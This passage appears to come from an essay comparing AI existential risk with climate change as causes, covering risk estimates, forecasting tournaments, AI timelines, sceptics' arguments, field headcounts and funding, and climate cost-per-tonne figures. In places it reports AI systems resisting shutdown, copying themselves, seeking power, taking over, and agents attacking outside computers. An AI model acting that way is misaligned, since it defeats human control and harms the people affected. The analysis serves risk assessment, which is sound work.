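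There is less evidence for the third step. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 concluded, according to Axios, that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. The report reached that conclusion early in the year, before much of the progress that alarmed Christiano.

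Nobody has direct evidence for the fourth step. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover, or soon afterwards if the environment became uninhabitable. But he allows that people might survive a takeover, which he would still regard as the end of human self-determination. An estimate of deaths therefore can't treat the probability of takeover as the probability of extinction.

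### Estimates from individual judgment

Ord's *The Precipice*, published in 2020, contains the best-known comparison between AI and climate change. One table in the book gives his estimates of the chance that each danger will cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years:

| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI whose goals conflict with ours | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
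| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| All dangers, including others not shown here | 1 in 6 |

Ord rates AI a hundred times as dangerous to humanity's future as climate change. He formed his estimates of the two risks by weighing the arguments, and he warns that they could easily be wrong by a factor of three. The estimates include collapses that people survive and exclude deaths from climate change that don't threaten humanity's future, so the ratio doesn't apply to deaths among people alive today.

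The philosopher Joe Carlsmith showed more of his working. In a 2021 report he split the route to an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six conditions, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the previous ones held:

- People can build AI that plans strategically and outperforms them at important tasks (65%).
- They have strong incentives to build it (80%).
- Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use (40%).
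- Some of these systems seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
- The problem grows until humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
- That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the six gives

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05.$$

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Progress in 2026 has made the first two conditions look almost certain. Setting both to 100% and leaving the others unchanged doubles his original estimate to about 10%, so most of the remaining disagreement is about whether safe AI is hard to build and whether people could contain a failure. Splitting the problem into conditions can also bias the estimate downward, because multiplying many probabilities tends to give a small number and the list omits routes to disaster that nobody thought of.

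### Surveys and forecasting tournaments

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Each respondent was asked one of three questions about the chance of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% for two of the questions and 10% for the third. Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. However, 68% of all respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones.

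The Forecasting Research Institute had run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament a year earlier, in which participants made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. Some were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier prediction contests, mostly on politics and economics. Grace and colleagues report that the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI specialist gave it 3%.

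Both groups still rated AI the most likely cause of extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests this may be because an AI could hunt down survivors.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newest forecasts date from May and June 2026. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute asked a standing panel to estimate, under two scenarios, how likely AI is to kill more than a tenth of the people alive within a five-year period. In the "slow" scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the "rapid" one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

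| AI kills more than 10% of people | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are the median answers of the experts on the panel. They attributed about two thirds of the century's risk of a catastrophe on that scale to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Experts and superforecasters also agreed that AI will more likely than not cause a much smaller disaster by 2050, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

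With 8 billion people at risk, the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, and the AI specialists' 3% to 240 million. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would kill 800 million people, so the panel's figures for 2100 amount to at least 16 million expected deaths if AI progress is slow and at least 80 million if it is rapid. Even the superforecasters' figure is within the previous section's estimate of 24 to 41 million deaths from climate change this century, although they think AI will most probably not cause extinction.

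### What insiders said in 2026

People who work at AI companies tend to give higher numbers. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, then told the BBC that 10% was not an unreasonable estimate, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). He has also said that anyone giving such a number is "just making a wild guess".

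Christiano's statements are easy to misquote. In September, according to Infobae, he estimated a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and a 15% chance within three. In November he compared the chance of a takeover to a coin flip, assuming that companies built AI in the fastest and easiest way they could. He expects them to be more careful and hopes the real probability is much lower, though he still considers it "exceptionally high". He gave no figure for the realistic case and said that any number would be a subjective opinion.

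Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could cover much besides mass death. In his 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He argues that politicians then swung too far the other way and began to base decisions about AI on its opportunities rather than its risks.

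These people know the newest systems better than almost anyone else. But they may have joined the field because they already believed AI was dangerous, and some work for organisations that benefit from attention or donations.

### AI timelines

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will match or exceed the best human experts. They matter here because the panel's experts thought a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely if AI progress is rapid. In 2023, researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047.

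The most closely watched forecasts now come from the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The group has since revised its dates several times. In December 2025 it postponed its date for superintelligence to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns*. By April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved one member's date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasts hardly changed in August, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

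The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

Their main reason was an estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR had concluded that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. They extended several trends, including the share of research tasks that Anthropic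 has automated, and most of the resulting dates fell between early 2027 and mid-2028.

Those methods draw on overlapping evidence, much of it from one company, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 for the total speed-up, and its researchers used private data that outsiders cannot check. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who takes the danger very seriously, puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than as a possibility.

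To see how much this matters for deaths, let *r* be the probability of rapid progress by 2030, and treat every other future as slow. The panel's medians then give a chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 of roughly

$$P = 0.10\,r + 0.02\,(1-r).$$

*P* is 4% when *r* is 25% and 8% when *r* is 75%. Shorter timelines can therefore double the estimate, but they don't show whether to start from the panel's numbers, Ord's or the superforecasters'.

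### Why these numbers are weak

Forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened before. An AI takeover has no precedents, or only disputed ones. Some people compare AI to earlier technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity. Others compare it to the arrival of a more intelligent species, and point to the large mammals that died out when humans reached new continents.

Answers also depend heavily on wording. When Grace and colleagues asked about extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, the median answer was 5%. When they asked about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, the median was 10%, even though a narrower event cannot be more likely. The surveyed researchers' timelines had a similar problem. They expected machines to be able to do every *task* better than humans by 2047, but to be able to take over every *occupation*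 only by 2116.

Research that accompanied the Persuasion Tournament found a much larger effect. Some respondents first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. A reduction of that size would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million. Such examples may act as anchors that pull later answers towards them, but a percentage scale may also pull answers towards whole numbers like 5 and 10.

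Katja Grace doubts that this undermines her survey. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she replies that the effect has appeared only once as far as she knows, and that someone who means 0.0001% would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. Researchers who had thought hard about the subject also gave similar or slightly higher numbers than those who had not. These are fair reasons to think the 5% represents what researchers believe, but they don't show that the belief is accurate. Grace herself calls the forecasts rough estimates.

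Self-selection is a smaller problem for her survey than critics often suppose. Only 15% of the people she contacted took part, but the invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median of 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50% on a similar question among the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard. People who choose to attend such an event are not typical, but the event also took place more than two years after her survey, and the question was worded slightly differently.

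Many estimates of the risk cannot be compared. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that experts often give no time frame and that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or something vaguer. News reports add to the confusion. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (July 2026) cited an expert survey as giving a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or do mass harm that could kill millions. But in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study behind the report, a "catastrophic" outcome could mean over a million deaths, over $100 billion of damage or the collapse of democratic norms, so a sufficiently costly cyberattack would qualify even if it killed nobody.

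Asking AI models doesn't help much either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered Grace's question. The median answer was 10%, and the answers varied much less than those of human experts. But developers train these models on overlapping collections of human writing, in which 10% is a very common answer, so the models' answers are far from independent.

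### When forecasters tried to settle their disagreement

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project for which the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, in the spring of 2023. The two groups worked together for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The small changes after such long discussion suggest that the disagreement doesn't come from one side simply overlooking something.

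The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so laziness and misunderstanding do not explain the result. Both groups also expected powerful AI, giving a probability of around 90% that it would exceed human performance in almost all economically important kinds of mental work by 2100.

The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics also thought AI systems were less likely to develop lethal goals, and that killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI. They were more confident that society would respond to danger in time. The two groups' forecasts were much closer for the chance that AI would severely harm humanity over the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30% and the worried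 group at 40%.

Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the sceptics and the worried group. Their particular disagreements stemmed from a difference in how much they trusted long chains of reasoning. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and wanted demonstrations, while the worried group gave more weight to theory.

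A commenter on the report on the Effective Altruism Forum sided with the sceptics, writing that if an argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good records of prediction, that is a strong sign that it is not good enough to overcome the usual failure of long arguments about the future. In the worried participants' view, however, avoiding extinction also requires many things to go right, so the optimistic view depends on a long chain of reasoning too.

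Superforecasters have a record of accuracy on questions that resolve within a few years, but they may not be as accurate on questions about 2100. Effective altruists and staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded the project, recommended the members of the worried group, so the group's 20% estimate does not represent AI experts in general. But the incidents of 2026 are closer to the demonstrations the sceptics wanted than anything available in 2023. Someone who shared the sceptics' outlook then now has reason to estimate a risk above 0.12%, though how far above is unclear.

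### The sceptics' case

In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 55% of AI researchers said that people's concerns about future AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. But experts may lack relevant knowledge too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI specialists had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

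Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the most developed version of the sceptical view in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They call AI "normal" because they think it is like electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge. Inventing a method takes much less time than turning it into products and reorganising hospitals, factories and governments to use them. Regulators and managers adopt new technology especially slowly where mistakes can kill. On this view, a jump in laboratory test scores is weak evidence of how soon AI will transform the world.

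Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. A highly capable system can be harmless if it has no access to weapons, money or infrastructure. They argue that the usual catastrophe scenario assumes people will give enormous power to a system that has not proved reliable in less important work, and that businesses have good reasons not to do this. People can limit a system's permissions, monitor it and build in ways to shut it off, even if nobody has found a way to guarantee that its goals are right. To counter misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen defences such as computer security and pandemic protection than rely on making every model refuse harmful requests. They don't offer their own probability of extinction as an alternative to Ord's, because they think nobody has the evidence to estimate one.

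Members of the AI Futures Project replied in 2025 that people were already adopting AI far faster than earlier technologies, often without waiting for their employers' permission. More importantly, an AI company can use AI to speed up its own research without anyone else adopting it, so a laboratory might change in one year even if hospitals take twenty.

The two sides then published a joint statement in November 2025, in which they agreed about a good deal. Both expected AI to remain a normal technology until it became much more capable, and accepted that an AI able to do everything people can do would not be normal if it arrived within a few years. Much of their dispute is therefore about timelines, where the evidence of 2026 has favoured the AI Futures Project.

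The evidence on whether people will stay in control is more mixed. Companies gave AI agents enough freedom to attack outside computers before understanding how the agents would behave, the kind of carelessness that Narayanan and Kapoor think businesses have reason to avoid. But people noticed the attacks, and OpenAI paused its most advanced training after one of them, according to NDTV. Some of the panel's forecasters expect more such responses, with smaller disasters forcing governments to act before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. That would require the early failures to be visible and survivable, and governments would have little time to respond if AI research speeds up as much as Christiano expects.

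## How many people and how much money each problem already has

Far fewer people work on AI safety than on climate change, as premise 4 requires, but the size of the gap depends heavily on what is counted. The ratio is about 30,000 to one if climate work includes every clean energy job and AI safety includes only the staff of specialist organisations. The ratio of philanthropic budgets is ten to one or less, using the AI safety funding expected for 2026. An extra AI safety worker looks thousands of times more valuable under the first ratio than under the second, because *N* is the denominator of the formula.

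### Climate money and climate workers

The largest figure in use is total climate finance. *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues), the annual count by the research group Climate Policy Initiative, puts it at just over $2 trillion in 2024 and provisionally at $2.06 trillion in 2025. That is about double the 2020 total, although annual growth slowed from 30% in 2021 to about 2.5% in 2025.

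Most of this money is ordinary investment. In 2024 commercial lenders supplied $572 billion, companies $327 billion, and households $333 billion, for things like electric cars, heat pumps and rooftop solar panels. Grants made up only $134 billion, about one dollar in fifteen. The rest was debt and equity, and most providers of those expect a return. India's *Methodological Considerations on the Climate Policy Initiative's Global Landscape of Climate Finance*, a submission to a United Nations review of climate finance, calls for closer examination of the headline figure's scope, method and data.

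Philanthropic funding is much smaller. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates that foundations and individuals gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion to limit climate change in 2024, about 2.1% of all giving worldwide. Foundations gave $6 billion of this, more than twice as much as in 2020 (Menon and Dooley, 2026, *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020*).

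Headcounts vary just as widely. Menon and Dooley report about 35 million clean-energy jobs in 2023, including electricians and factory workers as well as engineers. Nobody seems to have published a separate count of climate researchers and advocates, the people most comparable to AI safety workers. As a rough guess, if a year of one person's work costs $150,000 with overheads, the philanthropic total of $11.7–18.4 billion would pay for about 80,000 to 120,000 people. The true number could be lower, because some of the money buys land and equipment, or higher, because the estimate leaves out scientists and officials on government salaries.

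### The AI safety headcount

The most widely used count of AI safety workers is Stephen McAleese's, from September 2025. He estimated that the field had about 1,100 workers, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. These are full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time on AI safety count as one. His estimate for 2022 was 400.

McAleese used Google and an AI research tool to search for organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many staff at each worked on AI safety. He found 68 active technical organisations and 45 non-technical ones. The technical workforce had grown by about 21% a year since 2010.

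The method counts only people at organisations known for AI safety, so it misses others who do the work. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, at Berkeley, pointed out that many academics study AI safety without using the label, that several Chinese groups were missing, and that his own centre had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed. Other counts were too high. McAleese counted 25 people at a Cambridge centre where, according to someone who works there, perhaps a quarter of the work is relevant to the risks of advanced AI.

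No comparable count exists for 2026, but there are signs of rapid growth. Training programmes expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete AI safety fellowships this year. Two leading machine-learning conferences accepted 999 AI safety papers in 2026, already more than the 744 that three conferences accepted in 2025. Only about one in six of the 2026 papers had a traceable link to a specialist safety organisation or funder. A count of such organisations therefore probably misses most people who publish on AI safety, though many of them work on it only part-time.

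If McAleese's whole total had also grown by 21%, it would have reached about 1,300 by September 2026. If half of this year's fellows stay in the field, they will add another 1,000 or more, and academics outside the specialist organisations could add a similar number. A reasonable guess for the end of 2026 is 2,000 to 5,000 people, with 3,000 as a round figure.

### Money for AI safety, spent and promised

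Funding has grown faster than the workforce. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the grantmaker committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The grantmaker expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

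Money committed in one year may be spent over several. For example, Redwood Research is due to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is due to receive $68 million over three. Spending in 2026 will therefore be lower than the headline figure.

Other funders gave roughly $150 million in 2025, which brings the total to about $500 million. Their plans for 2026 suggest a total of around $1.8 billion, though this counts some money twice because funders also give to one another. The 2026 figure includes a guess of $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI.

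The OpenAI Foundation has promised much more than it has given. The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* describes the $1 billion as an early part of a $25 billion commitment. The foundation will split the money between medical research, the economic effects of AI, community programmes and "AI resilience". Only the last covers AI safety, and OpenAI counts biosecurity in it alongside independent testing, standards and research to make models safer. The foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) lists $50 million in grants from its first fund to community organisations and to groups that use AI in areas such as health.

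Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 created a far larger pool of possible donations. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), the company has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, employees have pledged some of theirs, and the company will add up to three shares for each one they pledge. The fund, the pledges and the matches were worth about $144 billion at the closing price on 23 November. The seven founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the flotation price. The company's filing describes those promises as voluntary and revocable, and the founders may have to wait up to a year before they can sell all their shares.

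Much of this money may go to other causes. Bradley Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that Anthropic will keep its safety research in-house and has named the effects of AI on jobs as a possible use for the fund. An Associated Press report carried by KSL describes charities for animals and the global poor preparing for donations from Anthropic's staff. It also quotes Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, as saying that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

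| Money | Amount | Status | For AI safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | $351 million | Committed | Yes |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | Over $1 billion | Partly committed, partly expected | Yes |
| OpenAI Foundation, first fund | $50 million | Awarded | No |
| OpenAI Foundation, following year | At least $1 billion | Promised | A small part |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Shares set aside, no timetable for giving | Undecided |
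| Anthropic employees' pledges and matches | About $70 billion | Pledged, mostly locked until spring 2027 | Donors will choose |
| Anthropic founders | $112 billion | Revocable pledge | Undecided |

Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that this figure comes from a model and that nobody has committed the money.

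### The ratio on different bases

These figures give very different ratios between the two fields:

| What is counted | Climate | AI safety | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clean-energy jobs against specialist safety staff | 35 million | 1,100 | 32,000 |
| All climate finance against safety grants, 2025 | $2.06 trillion | $0.5 billion | 4,000 |
| Researchers and advocates against specialist safety staff | 80,000–120,000 | 1,100 | 70–110 |
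| Researchers and advocates against a broader safety count | 80,000–120,000 | 3,000 | 27–40 |
| Philanthropy (climate 2024, AI safety 2025) | $11.7–18.4 billion | $0.5 billion | 23–37 |
| Philanthropy (climate 2024, AI safety expected for 2026) | $11.7–18.4 billion | $1.8 billion | 7–10 |

The first two rows are unfair to climate work, because they count solar installers and car loans for climate but only specialist staff and grants for AI safety. The fourth row is the most relevant to someone choosing between research or advocacy jobs in the two fields, although both of its headcounts rest on guesses. It implies that AI safety is about 30 times as neglected as climate change. That is a large difference, but the figures for total climate finance suggest one a hundred times larger.

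Commercial investment mostly doesn't reduce the need for advocacy. Badly designed electricity markets still need reform after a family buys a heat pump, and cheap clean technology may make the campaigner's case easier to win. Investment does remove the need for some campaigns, such as those against coal plants that close because solar power is cheaper.

Whichever *N* someone chooses, they have to measure tractability on the same basis. Abraham and colleagues put the minimum investment needed at $6.2 trillion a year by 2035, three times the present flow. If that would solve the rest of the problem, about 1.6 doublings of climate finance would be enough, and each would solve roughly 60% of it. Doubling climate philanthropy alone would achieve far less. Dividing by $2 trillion while using a tractability estimate for $15 billion of philanthropy understates the value of climate work by a factor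 of more than 100.

### Spending on the other side

AI safety workers are also greatly outnumbered by people making AI more powerful. Anthropic alone has 5,300 employees, almost five times as many people as McAleese counted in the whole field of AI safety. Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggested in March that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Anthropic also raised $81.3 billion in its IPO and another $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). That is about 60 times what AI safety funders plan to give in 2026.

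The balance is much better for climate change, where investment in clean energy is now about twice investment in fossil fuels. But heavy spending on AI capabilities can make another safety worker either more or less valuable. It can make the problem larger by bringing dangerous systems closer, which raises *S*. It can also leave safety researchers less time to finish their work or make their results obsolete, which lowers *T*. Capabilities researchers shouldn't be counted in *N*, because they don't use up opportunities for safety research, but the comparison should still include them because their work is one reason safety work might fail.

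### Neglected parts of climate work

Some parts of the climate field receive far less money than the field-wide average suggests. Energy, transport and buildings receive nearly 95% of the money spent on cutting emissions. In 2024 industry received $29 billion, farming, forests and fisheries $21 billion, and waste $10 billion. Adaptation, which protects people from the warming that happens anyway, received $64 billion, or about 3% of all climate finance. The least developed countries received $36 billion, and international public funding for them fell by 24% in a year.

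Philanthropy is also unevenly spread, with over 70% of the foundation money directed to a single country or region going to the United States and Europe. Foundations spent nearly $80 million on food and agriculture in Africa in 2024, according to Menon and Dooley. That was more than double the 2023 figure, but less than a quarter of what Coefficient Giving alone committed to AI safety in 2025. An extra person working on food and agriculture in Africa might prevent many times as many climate deaths as the average climate worker, because hunger is the largest cause of death in the World Health Organization's estimate.

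*There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people should look for neglected solutions instead of neglected problems. Its climate example is protecting rainforests, which it says only a few organisations work on. A commenter replied that this was badly wrong, because almost nothing in climate philanthropy is as well funded as natural solutions. People outside a field can easily think work is neglected because they don't know who is already doing it.

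Another commenter warned that a neglected solution in a crowded field is more likely to have been rejected for a good reason, because many informed people have had the chance to work on it. A third thought climate solutions differ too little in effectiveness to make climate change the best cause for someone focused on existential risk, but still wanted 1–5% of people to work on climate change's most neglected and promising parts. Industry and farming also get little money partly because their business models are uncertain, an obstacle that policy work might remove.

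### Does neglect make extra effort more valuable?

The same suspicion applies to AI safety. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* describes a case in which every other donor shares your values, has the same information and gives sensibly. These donors would move money from less effective causes to more effective ones until an extra dollar did equal good in all the causes they funded. You could then infer nothing about where to give from a small budget, and a cause with no money at all would probably be a bad one.

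The post's model makes the problem precise. Suppose the good done by a cause with resources *r* is

$$(p + u)\ln r,$$

where *p* is how important and tractable the cause looks to you, and *u* is what you have missed. An extra unit of resources then does (*p* + *u*)/*r* of good. If others give at random, *u* has no connection with *r*, and halving *r* doubles the expected value of your help. But if others can see some of *u*, they will give more to causes where it is high, so a small *r* is also a warning that *u* may be low. If one of two causes that look equally good to you has ten times the resources, it may be ten times better in ways you can't see, and your help would then be worth the same in either.

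This weakens premise 4 less if earlier funders stayed away from AI safety because they thought advanced AI was a century off, or because the people it might harm couldn't pay them. The post recommends looking for causes that others neglect for reasons like these, which are unrelated to how much good extra effort would do. Coefficient Giving's recent expansion is some evidence that AI safety was such a cause. Its staff cite shorter AI timelines and say they are finding many more projects they want to fund, though they also have a stake in the field's success.

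Broi, in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, questions the movement's broader assumption that returns diminish as a problem gets more people and money, and that the easiest opportunities go first. Political campaigns are an exception. Raising support for a bill from 20% to 45% may achieve nothing, while the next few votes pass it, so someone joining a large campaign close to victory could do more good than someone starting a small one. This could favour climate policy, which has strong campaigns in many countries, but it could equally favour AI regulation, where public concern has grown quickly in 2026.

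Research may not fit the usual picture of diminishing returns either. In the comments on the neglectedness post, one reader cited evidence that new ideas are getting harder to find. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The post's author replied that each researcher now adds 58,000 times as many transistors a year as in that period, because each doubling is so much bigger. Whether returns are falling therefore depends on whether progress is measured in percentage or absolute terms. Lives saved are an absolute quantity, but nobody knows whether progress in AI safety behaves like either measure.

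*Replace neglectedness* makes a different argument for increasing returns. As people reduce the risk of extinction, humanity can expect a longer future, so preventing each remaining danger protects more lives. This argument applies mainly to people who give moral weight to future generations. *Against neglectedness* argues more generally that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight with too little justification. These criticisms mean that a thirtyfold gap in headcount is weaker evidence than the formula makes it seem, though they don't show that crowded fields are usually better. Anyone who relies on the gap also needs an independent estimate of what extra workers in each field could do.

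### What a tenfold increase does

With logarithmic returns, making a field ten times larger cuts the value of adding one more worker by 90%. Growing tenfold takes about 3.3 doublings, so if each doubling solves 1% of the problem, the new workers together solve about 3.3% of it.

If climate change has 100,000 researchers and advocates and AI safety has 1,100, AI safety is about 90 times more neglected. If AI safety grew to 11,000 people while climate work stayed the same size, that factor would fall to about 9 and no longer make up for AI safety being ten times harder. By McAleese's figures, AI safety grew from 400 to 1,100 people between 2022 and 2025, which by itself reduced the value of an extra worker by almost two thirds.

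Money and workers have to be treated separately here. Suppose progress depends on both the money *M* and the number of workers *L*:

$$f(M,L) = T\left[a\log_2 M + (1-a)\log_2 L\right] + \text{constant},$$

where *a*, between 0 and 1, is the relative importance of money. Doubling both solves a share *T* of the problem, as before. The value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1/*M* and that of an extra worker to 1/*L*. A sixfold increase in funding, about what Coefficient Giving expects between 2024 and 2026, therefore cuts the value of an extra dollar by five sixths but doesn't reduce the value of an extra worker at all, unless the money also attracts more workers.

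More money could make an extra worker in AI safety more valuable. Coefficient Giving reports that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own grantmaking is limited mainly by staff time. The argument for moving people into AI safety is therefore stronger at present than the argument for moving donations. If half of Berger's projected $40 billion a year went to AI safety, the field would have more philanthropic money than climate mitigation had in 2024, but might still have far fewer workers.

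The number of workers will not stay low for long if that money pays for salaries. A climate researcher who needs two years to retrain should compare the fields as they will be then. If the AI safety workforce doubled each year, an extra worker would by then be worth a quarter as much as one today.

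## What one more worker achieves in each field

A thirtyfold gap in headcount matters little if an extra worker in the smaller field achieves nothing. Charities and forum writers have tried to estimate what one more worker, or the money to pay for one, achieves. Their estimates differ by a factor of hundreds for climate work and tens of thousands for AI safety.

### Climate work: from dollars to tonnes to lives

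Analysts estimate how many lives climate work saves by multiplying the tonnes of greenhouse gas it keeps out of the air by the deaths each tonne causes (the mortality cost of carbon). The tonnes are hard to estimate for advocacy or research, because the effect of such work depends on what governments and companies do next.

Suppose a $5 million campaign raises the chance of a law passing by one percentage point, and the law would avert 500 million tonnes. The campaign averts five million tonnes in expectation, at $1 each:

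$$\text{cost per tonne} = \frac{\text{cost of the campaign}}{\text{change in the law's chances} \times \text{tonnes the law averts}}.$$

Economists can model how the law would affect emissions, but the one-percentage-point figure is a judgment. If the true figure is a tenth of a point, the cost is $10 a tonne.

In 2018 Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, made an influential estimate of what it costs to avert a tonne of emissions by funding the Clean Air Task Force, an American policy group. Its central figure was about $0.29, with a range from $0.03 to $5.50. Giving Green, which recommends climate charities, estimates $0.15 a tonne for climate activism in its "realistic" scenario. Its other scenarios run from $0.07 a tonne to one in which every $1.04 *adds* a tonne, because activism makes bipartisan bills harder to pass in the US. Giving Green considers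 that outcome very unlikely.

These figures are far below the cost of most direct measures. *Longterm cost-effectiveness of Founders Pledge's Climate Change Fund*, a forum post, lists estimates equivalent to $25 a tonne for wind subsidies and $500 for solar panel subsidies. Advocacy can be cheaper because a small charity may redirect a large government budget. Advocacy for clean-technology research can also cut emissions everywhere, because other countries can use a technology that one country has made cheap. One estimate of the cost for a think tank that campaigns for such research is about two cents a tonne, even though it gives the think tank's donors only a tenth of the credit.

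Critics have questioned whether some of the policies cut emissions at all. Part of the case for the Clean Air Task Force was its support for 45Q, an American tax credit for capturing carbon dioxide. *Climate recommendations in EA* argues that without the credit, cheap wind power might have replaced the coal plants involved, so a cautious estimate should allow for the possibility that the credit raises emissions.

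Ackva, who manages the Founders Pledge climate fund, thinks the 2018 analysis "radically underestimated the real uncertainty in both directions", and he no longer relies on it. He starts instead from direct action, which can reliably avert a tonne for $100. Advocacy might achieve ten times as much per dollar, and advocacy that develops new technology, prevents countries from building long-lived polluting plants or attracts other donors might achieve ten times more again. This gives $1 a tonne, and he considers $0.10 to $10 a reasonable range. The range is this wide because two uncertain factors are multiplied. If each factor of ten could be anything from 3 to 30, the two together could be 9 to 900, and the cost $0.11 to $11 a tonne.

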